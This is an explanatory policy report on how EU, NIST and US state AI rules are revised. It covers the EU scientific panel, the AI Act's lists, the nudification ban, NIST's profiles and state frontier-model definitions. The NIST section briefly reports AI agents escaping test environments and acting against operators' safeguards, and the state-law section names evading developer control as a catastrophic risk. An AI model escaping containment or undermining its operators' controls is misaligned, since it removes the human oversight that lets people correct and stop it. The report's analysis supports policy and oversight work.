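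The panel also may not have needed an alert. The Commission was already questioning the two companies, and panel members had raised their questions with officials. An alert would have forced a decision within two weeks, but officials had clearly decided to act by then. The harder test will be a risk that worries the panel but not the Commission, and there is no public sign of such a case yet.

Better procedures wouldn't solve every problem of evidence, because requesting documents doesn't help when the developer has no record of an event. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that the Commission lacked a complete picture of the incidents, even though companies had sent reports, and that officials sometimes learned of them from the press. She added that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing.

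### National quotas

The Commission had to consider nationality as well as expertise when it chose the panel's 60 members. The regulation requires at least one member from each EU country, and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as a qualified person applies and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. None of these countries can have more than three members, and together their nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60.

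While the Commission was still choosing the panel's members, Kai Zenner argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national quotas were a mistake. Zenner works for Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, but was giving his personal view. He says member states used their power to approve the implementing regulation to press the Commission for quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have somebody ready to deal with the most advanced AI. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for gaps in expertise and look for people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies. He preferred specialists because earlier EU expert groups had contained only generalists, with mixed results. He also wanted members in their 20s and 30s who were working on frontier AI themselves. As an example he gave the Code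 of Practice, which he thought owed much of its adoption to vice-chairs with hands-on expertise who worked long hours.

There is a decent case for drawing the panel's members from many countries. Under the regulation, national authorities can ask the panel for help with their own enforcement, so experts from many countries are useful in practice. A panel drawn from three or four large countries would also have less authority with the other governments, which sit on the AI Board and have a say over delegated acts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome and a member of the panel, said in Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* that its purpose is to pool Europe's scientific capacity, which he counts among the continent's main resources.

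All 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway have at least one member on the final list, and seven countries have the maximum of three. Nationals of these 29 countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum. The other 11 members include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel also includes people with the background Zenner wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI. Both organisations test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. So the quotas didn't keep specialists out altogether, but without knowing who applied, it is impossible to judge whether they kept out better ones.

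Nationality is a rough measure of diversity. Of the three Italian members, only Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy; the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Cambridge lists three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on the panel, including the chair. Those five have five different nationalities, so they count as spread across Europe under the quota. But colleagues from one research centre may share assumptions about which risks matter, which is a concern for a panel that is supposed to spot what others have missed.

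### Independence from companies and from the Commission

During their term, panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably look like a conflict, including relevant circumstances of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations along with members' CVs.

Former employees of AI companies can serve on the panel. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Zenner thinks that the best people in the field will often have had some dealings with industry, and that this is acceptable if enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial. That seems right for a body with 60 members, where no single person can decide a vote. This approach works less well when the Commission gives a task to a rapporteur and two contributors, so the secretariat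 has to check for conflicts of interest before anyone starts.

The panel is only partly independent of the Commission. Its members take instructions from nobody, and the Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. But the Commission chooses the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, and supplies the secretariat, which has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. It also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who spends weeks drafting an alert on their own initiative is unpaid, so members have little incentive to do work that the AI Office may not want.

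The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as its Lead Scientific Adviser, and in November the Commission still listed him as a member of the scientific panel. His two roles should help the panel and the office understand each other. They also mean that he could vote on sending an alert and then advise the office that decides whether to close it, unless he stood aside from one of these tasks.

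Confidentiality limits what panel members can do if the Commission doesn't act on an alert. Members sign a declaration that they won't reveal confidential information they acquire through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who does. If the AI Office closed an alert that rested on a company's private documents, the members who had read them couldn't make that evidence public. They could try to persuade the AI Board or gather new evidence for another alert, but that alert would go to the same office.

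## How does a new harm get onto the EU's lists of banned and high-risk uses?

Besides supervising powerful models, the EU regulates particular uses of AI, whichever model is behind them. Article 5 of the AI Act lists banned practices, such as social scoring, where an authority or company treats people badly because of a score for their general behaviour. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

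### Who can change each list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act, the same procedure as for the compute threshold. Article 7 of the Act sets two conditions. The use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, which are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It must also pose a risk of harm at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. To judge the risk, the Commission considers factors such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do.

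The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) interprets these conditions as ruling out additions based only on novelty or public concern. The Commission can also delete a use if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that the deletion wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

The eight areas limit this power considerably. Some respondents to a Commission consultation wanted AI for debt collection on the list, and officials thought it could fall under essential services or justice. If so, the Commission could add it on its own. AI companions, chatbots people use as friends or informal therapists, are harder to place because neither health nor personal relationships is one of the eight areas. Officials concluded that most of these chatbots don't match any listed use. If they don't fit any area either, only a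 new law could add them.

Only a new law can change Article 5, so the Commission would have to propose one, and the Parliament and the Council would have to agree on the text. A delegated act wouldn't be enough, because an outright product ban is hard to describe as a "non-essential" part of a law. Under the Commission's own test for suggesting a new ban, a practice has to undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way Article 5 doesn't cover, and other EU laws have to leave a gap.

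### The yearly review

*Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether either list needs changing and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. These reviews continue for as long as the Commission holds its power to adopt delegated acts. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also evaluate whether to widen the eight high-risk areas or add new ones.

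The Commission adopted its first yearly report on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Officials drew on three kinds of evidence, all from 2025 or earlier.

When member states were asked in May and June 2025, most of the governments at the meeting on banned practices saw no need to change the list of bans. The bans had applied only since February 2025, and enforcement wouldn't start until August 2026, so governments had little experience to judge by. Many gave a similar answer about Annex III, the list of high-risk uses.

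The Commission also held a public consultation that summer and received 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of respondents suggested new bans, and about 20% suggested changes to Annex III. Officials counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so support for it may look stronger than it was.

Finally, officials reviewed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles largely from news reports. Almost half were outside the AI Act's scope or already covered by other EU laws. About 30% deserved closer study, and two-thirds of those (roughly 760) related to the list of bans. These shares are only a rough guide to which harms are common, because news reports are an incomplete record of harm and many of the incidents happened outside Europe.

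The Commission identified one potential gap in the bans, for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. Article 5 already banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, but officials concluded that those bans didn't fit because an image generator doesn't manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour. In its report, the Commission announced further analysis but no proposal for a new ban.

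Officials decided that existing rules covered many of the other suggestions, and that some of the rest described uses that weren't harmful enough to list. They marked some concerns for further monitoring, including AI companions, debt collection, tenant screening, emotion recognition in migration, and political disinformation. One member state wanted a ban on AI systems intended for developing or spreading malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws dealt with that risk well enough. The Commission didn't recommend any additions to Annex III.

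The first yearly assessment came out ten months after the consultation closed. It described the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus as still under way, although a week earlier the Council's representative had promised in writing to approve an Omnibus text that banned the systems in question. The next assessment is due in 2026. The Commission has said it will coordinate evidence collection with national authorities beforehand, which should help.

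### How the ban on intimate imagery became law

DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, drew wide press coverage in June 2019. When EU lawmakers settled the AI Act in late 2023, they required people who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to label them, but a label does little for somebody whose fake nude picture is already circulating.

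The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, did not contain a ban, although several people had raised the problem of AI-generated nude images in that summer's consultation. The Commission presented the bill as a way to simplify the AI Act, and wrote that the amendments would not affect which AI systems the Act regulates or what it requires of them.

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including some children. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Grok probably influenced the timing of the final Omnibus, but this is an inference, because the recitals refer to the "widespread use" of such systems without naming Grok.

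By late February, Spain had proposed adding the ban to the Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records governments' replies. Ireland supported the ban but wanted careful drafting. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Belgium agreed with the aim but didn't want the ban to slow the bill down, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers' view on including it. Finland opposed adding any new bans because they could delay a bill that companies needed well before August.

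In the Parliament, the bill went to the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, drafted the report. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), the two committee chairs presented the compromise with the Council as a single amendment. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and passed no other amendments.

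| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus without a ban | – |
| 26 February 2026 | Deadline for governments' comments on a text to which Spain wants to add the ban | 3.3 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its first amendments to the bill | 0.9 |
| 13 May 2026 | Council's representative promises to approve the agreed text | 1.6 |
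| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the agreed text | 1.1 |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force | 1.3 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban starts to apply | 4.2 |

The process took a little over twelve months from the Commission's proposal and at least nine from Spain's. It took nearly seven and a half years from the DeepNude coverage, and most of that time passed before any EU lawmaker took up a ban.

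### What the ban covers

The first part of the ban covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicts the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second part covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law allows someone to handle it, as it may for police investigations or safety testing.

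For companies that supply AI systems, the ban applies in two situations. In the first, the system's purpose is to make this material, as with a "nudification" app. In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second situation can cover general chatbots and image generators, even if their makers never intended such a use. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material.

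Lawmakers limited the ban in several ways. Developers can still build the technical capability. The ban exempts cartoonish pictures and edits that don't expose more of a person's body, such as a new background. A company that offers a product for making intimate images of consenting adults needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. If better filters become standard, companies may therefore have to adopt them without any change to the law. But a company can't be certain in advance whether its filters are good enough, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

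The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). That same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

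### Would it have happened without an open bill?

Without the Omnibus, the EU probably wouldn't have changed its lists in 2026 in response to the Grok scandal. In most fields only the Commission can propose an EU law, so Spain couldn't have introduced its own bill. But governments can propose amendments to a bill already under negotiation, and the Omnibus happened to be under negotiation when the scandal broke.

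The yearly review was moving more slowly. If the Commission had proposed a separate bill on 20 May 2026, the day it adopted its report, and the bill had gone through as quickly as the Omnibus, the ban would have started to apply in early June 2027, six months later than it did. Even that date is optimistic, since the report promised only more analysis and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

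The Omnibus also moved unusually fast because it had a deadline. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the bill had to be in force by then to postpone them. It came into force six days before that date. Finland's worry about delay was therefore reasonable, although the ban was only one of many things under negotiation. Even with strong public support, a separate bill on intimate imagery wouldn't have had that deadline to speed it up.

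A ban added to a bill already under negotiation can pass without an impact assessment. The Commission skipped one for the Omnibus because it regarded its own amendments as technical, and the ban, which is not technical, was added later. The recitals explain why lawmakers considered the ban a proportionate limit on free expression and business, and governments had a chance to comment on it. But nobody had to publish estimates of its costs or compare it with other options before the vote, as the Commission would normally do for a major proposal of its own.

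The process also depends a lot on luck. Even if the evidence about AI companions had been as strong as the evidence about nudification apps, someone would have needed to find a suitable bill, and the Omnibus is now closed. Article 112 guarantees that the Commission will review the lists every year, but not that anyone will propose a law when it finds a gap.

### The same law postponed the high-risk duties

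The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the start by a year, to August 2028. Protection against apps that produce fake nude pictures of people began in 2026, while protection for job applicants whom software might wrongly reject starts at the end of 2027.

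Defenders of the delay give mainly practical reasons. The technical standards meant to show companies how to meet the duties were late, as was much of the official guidance. Many member states hadn't yet set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Lawmakers concluded that starting on time would raise costs more than was justified. The Commission estimated that its original proposal as a whole would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs.

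The Commission first proposed that the Annex III duties start six months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Governments such as Denmark and Ireland preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. The final law sets a fixed start date of 2 December 2027, the latest the Commission's proposal would have allowed.

Civil-society groups called the Commission's wider simplification package a rollback of digital rights, and the EU's data-protection regulators raised concerns about the postponement in a joint opinion in January 2026. The critics have a good point that the postponement leaves people affected by hiring or welfare software without protection, although those people had no part in making the standards late.

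The intimate-imagery ban also weakens the argument about missing guidance, since the EU started applying one of its harshest rules while the guidelines were still a draft. Defenders of that argument could fairly reply that a ban on selling apps that undress people needs less explanation than a duty to manage the quality of training data. This reply is more convincing for nudification apps than for general chatbots, whose makers have to work out what counts as an adequate safeguard.

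The delay also gives companies 16 more months to put high-risk systems on the market that will be exempt from the new duties. Systems already on the market when the duties start in December 2027 are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that lawfully sells a single copy before then can keep selling the same system afterwards without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer's hiring software has no such deadline.

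Another, smaller delay ended on the day the ban began, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies whose generative AI was already on sale before August 2026 had until then to start marking its output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

Postponing the duties is likely to slow future changes to Annex III as well. In the 2026 report, the Commission repeatedly said it needed practical experience of the high-risk rules before it could judge whether the list had gaps. It thought a proper evaluation of the bans would need at least a year of application. If it applies the same standard to Annex III, that evidence won't exist until December 2028, and drafting a delegated act could easily take most of another year. The Commission could act sooner if it had strong evidence of harm from elsewhere, since Article 7 doesn't require it to wait. But any use it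 added to Annex III before December 2027 would carry no high-risk duties until then.

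## How does NIST revise its AI risk framework, and who decides what changes?

The US federal government's main shared text on AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, released on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST can't fine anyone who ignores it. Unlike the EU, the US has no general federal AI law that lists banned and high-risk uses.

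In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write the framework and update it periodically. Because the framework is voluntary, NIST doesn't have to follow the formal procedure US agencies use for binding rules, and Congress doesn't vote on changes. NIST's staff can revise it when they see fit and decide how widely to consult. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose head answers to the President, so the White House can also tell staff what to change.

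### A core text without a list of risks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Suppose a hospital is considering software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. Under "map", its staff would work out who could be harmed and how, for example by a wrong dose in the notes. Under "measure", they would test how often such errors occur. Under "manage", they would decide whether to buy the software and what checks to add. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three functions.

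The core text gives examples of harms and describes what makes an AI system trustworthy, such as being safe, secure, and fair with harmful bias managed. It has no compulsory risks like the four in the EU Code of Practice. It also sets no thresholds, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

NIST designed the framework this way partly so that it could "address new risks as they emerge". The hospital could apply the four functions to a danger that nobody had thought of in 2023, without any change to the text. It would have to know about the danger first, though. NIST encourages organisations to identify and track emerging risks, but a company could follow every step and still miss one.

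NIST names specific risks in "profiles", documents that apply a general framework to one technology, sector or kind of risk. A profile can add a dozen risks without changing the core, which was slow to write. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, an introductory page in its online resource centre, the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. Reopening the core would invite all of them to debate it again.

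### The review dates

NIST calls the framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews, but it set only one firm date for the core. It expects to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. NIST is already revising the framework in response to a White House instruction, but its notices don't present this revision as the 2028 review.

NIST set a tighter schedule for the Playbook, a companion document of suggested actions, and said it would review and integrate comments twice a year. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main web page on the subject, links to the Playbook but gives no history of its updates, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether NIST has kept to this schedule.

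Under NIST's numbering system, a minor revision of the core would become version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0. Some websites for compliance staff already describe these versions as though they existed. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog post from March, acknowledges in its opening lines that NIST hasn't published such a document. In June 2026, the latest version on NIST's main page was still 1.0.

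### The Generative AI Profile

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks before NIST released the framework, so the core was a poor fit for the most talked-about AI products almost from the start. In mid-2023, NIST set up a public working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST 270 days to produce a companion to the framework for these systems. NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on the deadline, 26 July 2024.

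The profile covers twelve kinds of risk, as summarised in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online guide:

- information that helps people make CBRN weapons
- confabulation, where a model confidently states things that are false
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts, such as the energy used in training
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it
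- information integrity, which includes misinformation
- information security, which includes cyberattacks
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content, including sexual images of people who haven't consented
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with data, models or software from other suppliers

NIST's list is much broader than the Code's. Both cover weapons and cyberattacks, and NIST's information integrity category overlaps with the Code's harmful manipulation, but NIST has no separate entry for loss of control. NIST's list also includes two harms that have been awkward for the EU. NIST named non-consensual sexual images 28 months before the EU's ban on systems that make them began to apply. Emotional attachment to chatbots, which doesn't fit easily under any of the AI Act's eight high-risk areas, has been on NIST's list since 2024. But it is much easier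 to add a risk to voluntary guidance than to a law, and a company that made a nudification app in 2024 could ignore NIST's profile.

NIST published the final profile nearly 20 months after the release of ChatGPT and nine months after the President set a deadline. Its later profiles suggest that it would have taken longer without the deadline, though it is impossible to know how long.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement that developers above a compute threshold report to the government. In an archived copy of *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) from that month, NIST said it had written the profile partly to fulfil the order. By June 2026 NIST had removed that statement from the page but still listed the profile.

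### Profiles without a deadline

NIST's next major profile, on cybersecurity, has progressed much more slowly. It builds on a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use to organise their defences. NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and then met with interested organisations until the middle of the year (Collins, 2025, *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*).

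NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025 and asked for comments by 30 January 2026. The draft covers three "focus areas": securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, it adds points about AI and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). A company that already uses the Cybersecurity Framework can therefore add the AI material to its existing work.

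NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. It had planned to publish the next version, the "initial public draft", during 2026. But in November, 21 months after the concept paper, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no newer draft. The initial public draft will presumably need its own round of comments before NIST can finish.

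The delay could matter a lot for the part on attacks. While NIST was reviewing comments, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, so NIST's drafters will have to account for attackers with far better tools than were available when they started. But some of the extra time may be useful, because a text finished in early 2026 might already need replacing.

The new name, "Cyber SI Profile", comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, but the order gives the new term the same scope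 as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Agencies don't have to alter historical documents, so the preliminary draft keeps "AI" in its title while the page that links to it uses "SI". Anyone searching for NIST's guidance now has to try both terms.

NIST has also started a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power and water. The profile is meant to point operators towards specific practices for managing AI risks. NIST released a concept note on 7 April 2026, but in June its main page listed no draft of the profile.

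### AI agents

NIST has handled the risks of AI agents, which take actions such as running code with little supervision, mostly through its cybersecurity guidance rather than the AI RMF.

NIST's most direct response came in October 2026, a few months after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments. With the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, NIST issued ten voluntary practices for developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover agents that act without instruction, during training or testing, in ways that undermine the operator's rules or safeguards. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

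This comes close to what the EU Code calls loss of control. NIST had in effect addressed a risk missing from its list of twelve without adding a thirteenth. But a company working through the Generative AI Profile won't find these practices there. The practices also focus on incidents during training and testing, so a business needs other guidance if an agent it bought misbehaves.

On 14 May, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November. Participants warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST now plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible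 second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The second part would be the bigger change, because an agent can do harm without a security breach.

A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft that extends its catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems to include attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December. This is the closest NIST has come to adding agents to a formal list of risks, but the draft covers people attacking agents, not agents causing harm by themselves.

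Members of a NIST consortium of outside organisations commented on the October practices. The consortium began in 2024 with "safety" in its name, but NIST dropped the word in late May 2026, saying it wanted the name to reflect broader goals that include innovation and adoption (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). The members who commented, however, belong to a task group on monitoring and containing agents, which most people would call safety work.

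### Removing material from the core

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for the work on AI incidents that led to the May workshop and the October practices. The plan also told NIST to remove material from the core. In a notice above the framework's text, NIST states that it is to revise version 1.0 "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

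The administration's reason was mainly free speech. It put the instruction in the plan's section on protecting free expression and American values, arguing that government policy shouldn't interfere with free expression. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had similarly promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", The National reported.

This argument is strongest for misinformation. Officials and companies can disagree about what is false. Because federal guidance treats misinformation as a risk, a company that wants to please the government might suppress lawful opinions, even if the guidance is voluntary. The argument has little to do with climate change, since a data centre's emissions aren't speech.

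Critics object that removing the words doesn't remove the harms. If software for sorting job applications rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the employer has a problem whatever NIST calls it, and guidance that avoids the subject makes the problem easier to miss. The White House also didn't base the instruction on evidence that these harms had become rarer, which is a serious flaw by the standard of reliability used earlier. Supporters could reply that the original text contained political choices too. Its Govern 3 section calls for organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks, which is partly a view about how to run an organisation.

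How much NIST removes depends on how it interprets "references". It could delete a few phrases and rewrite Govern 3, or it could go further and cut the guidance on harmful bias, which is part of NIST's description of trustworthy AI, and on environmental impact, which it asks organisations to assess. The instruction doesn't mention the Generative AI Profile, but three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) correspond closely to the three subjects on the White House's list. If NIST applied the same policy to the profile, it could remove all three.

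Business groups want a narrow revision. On 13 February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to Commerce Department officials, who were preparing what the letter called "targeted modifications" to the framework. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), the associations asked the department to preserve the framework's core structure and functions, partly because companies had invested heavily in using it. In the passages the journal quoted, they took no position on the three subjects to be removed.

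NIST does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026. In late August it still described a revised version as "in progress" and gave no date. NIST wrote the original in 18 months, and more than 16 months after the instruction, the 2023 text is still current, including the references that the White House wanted removed.

| Work | Who started it, and when | Progress by early December 2026 |
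|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | President Biden, October 2023, with a 270-day deadline | Final text after 9 months |
| Cyber AI (now SI) Profile | NIST, February 2025 | Preliminary draft after 10 months; no later draft as of November 2026 |
| Practices for agent incidents | White House, July 2025, as part of a wider request on AI incidents | Published after about 15 months |
| Removing references from the core | White House, July 2025 | No revised text after 16 months |
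| Critical-infrastructure profile | NIST, April 2026 | Concept note; no draft listed as of June 2026 |

The White House gave both instructions in the same document, and NIST finished the addition first, probably partly because it needed only a new document, whereas the deletion means reopening a text that hundreds of organisations helped to write. NIST may also have treated the escapes as more urgent. Revising the framework is further complicated by the new terminology, since the revised text would presumably have to use "super intelligence" throughout. Only the Generative AI Profile had a firm presidential deadline, and it reached a final text fastest. This is only one case, but it suggests that a deadline speeds up NIST more than an instruction alone.

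### When a change takes effect

Unlike a new EU rule, a new NIST text has no date on which it starts to apply, so the last stage of the revision lag depends on when other organisations decide to use it.

In February 2026, a partnership led by the US Treasury, with executives from over 100 financial institutions, announced a voluntary version of the framework for the financial industry, including banks and insurers. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the new version keeps NIST's four functions and adds 230 controls, which are specific actions for a company to take, such as adopting a policy on acceptable uses of AI.

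Voluntary guidance can also acquire some legal weight. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* advises companies that the cybersecurity profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. After a data breach, for example, a customer's lawyer might ask why the company hadn't taken steps that NIST recommends. A company might follow the profile to protect itself, although no law requires it to. This can start before NIST finishes the profile, since Mondaq's advice was about a preliminary draft.

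Adaptations like the financial one don't change when NIST changes its own text. If NIST deletes its references to diversity or climate change, any related controls that banks have adopted will stay until somebody revises them. This partly protects companies from swings in federal policy, but it also delays useful additions. If a bank adopted the 230 controls in early 2026, they won't include NIST's October practices on agents, and nobody has a duty to add those practices.

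## How do US state laws keep their definitions up to date?

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it let the Commerce Department revise that figure as the technology changed. The threshold was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Three states have since put the same number into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three clearly gives an agency the power that the Commerce Department had.

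### One set of definitions in three states

The wording is nearly the same in California's SB 53 (AGORA's online archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026 (New York State Senate text), and Illinois's SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
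- A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
- A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

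The incident also has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The part of the definition about crimes is quite flexible, since it covers most ways an AI agent acting alone could deliberately hurt people. The gaps are mostly in harms that people help to cause. If a criminal gang closely supervised a model while it attacked a hospital's computers, the attack would fall outside the definition, although the EU's Code would treat it as cyber offence. The definition also leaves out harms that build up over many small incidents, and it has no equivalent of the Code's harmful manipulation category.

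### Who can change the definitions

Only the state legislatures can rewrite these definitions, but each law requires an agency to advise them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Department of Technology | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general |
| First report due | 1 January 2027, then yearly | 2028, then yearly | 1 January 2029, then yearly |
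| Scope of recommendations | Frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer | Any part of the law | Any part of the law |
| Agency's power to write rules | Narrow, mainly to accept federal incident-reporting standards | General power to implement the law | No general power |

California's review comes first and has the most detailed instructions. The department has to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult universities, companies and open-source developers, among others. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company work out before training whether the law will cover it. The department then sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which doesn't have to act on them.

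California must check every year whether its compute and revenue thresholds are out of date, but the review doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". Nobody has to review that definition's list of dangers, although a new risk would have to be added there. The difference makes some sense, because compute thresholds go out of date predictably. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Lawmakers may also have wanted to decide for themselves what counts as a catastrophe.

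The department's instructions also make it likely to recommend a higher threshold as ordinary models pass 10^26 FLOP, because the definition of "frontier model" it recommends has to apply to models at the frontier. Yet the Legislature found in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. The EU has the same disagreement over whether a threshold should track the leading models or a fixed level of danger.

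New York's office can adopt rules "to implement" the RAISE Act. It could probably use them to explain what "expert-level assistance" means, for example, but an agency can't normally use such a power to replace a number or list that the legislature wrote. The law also lets the office consider extra reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

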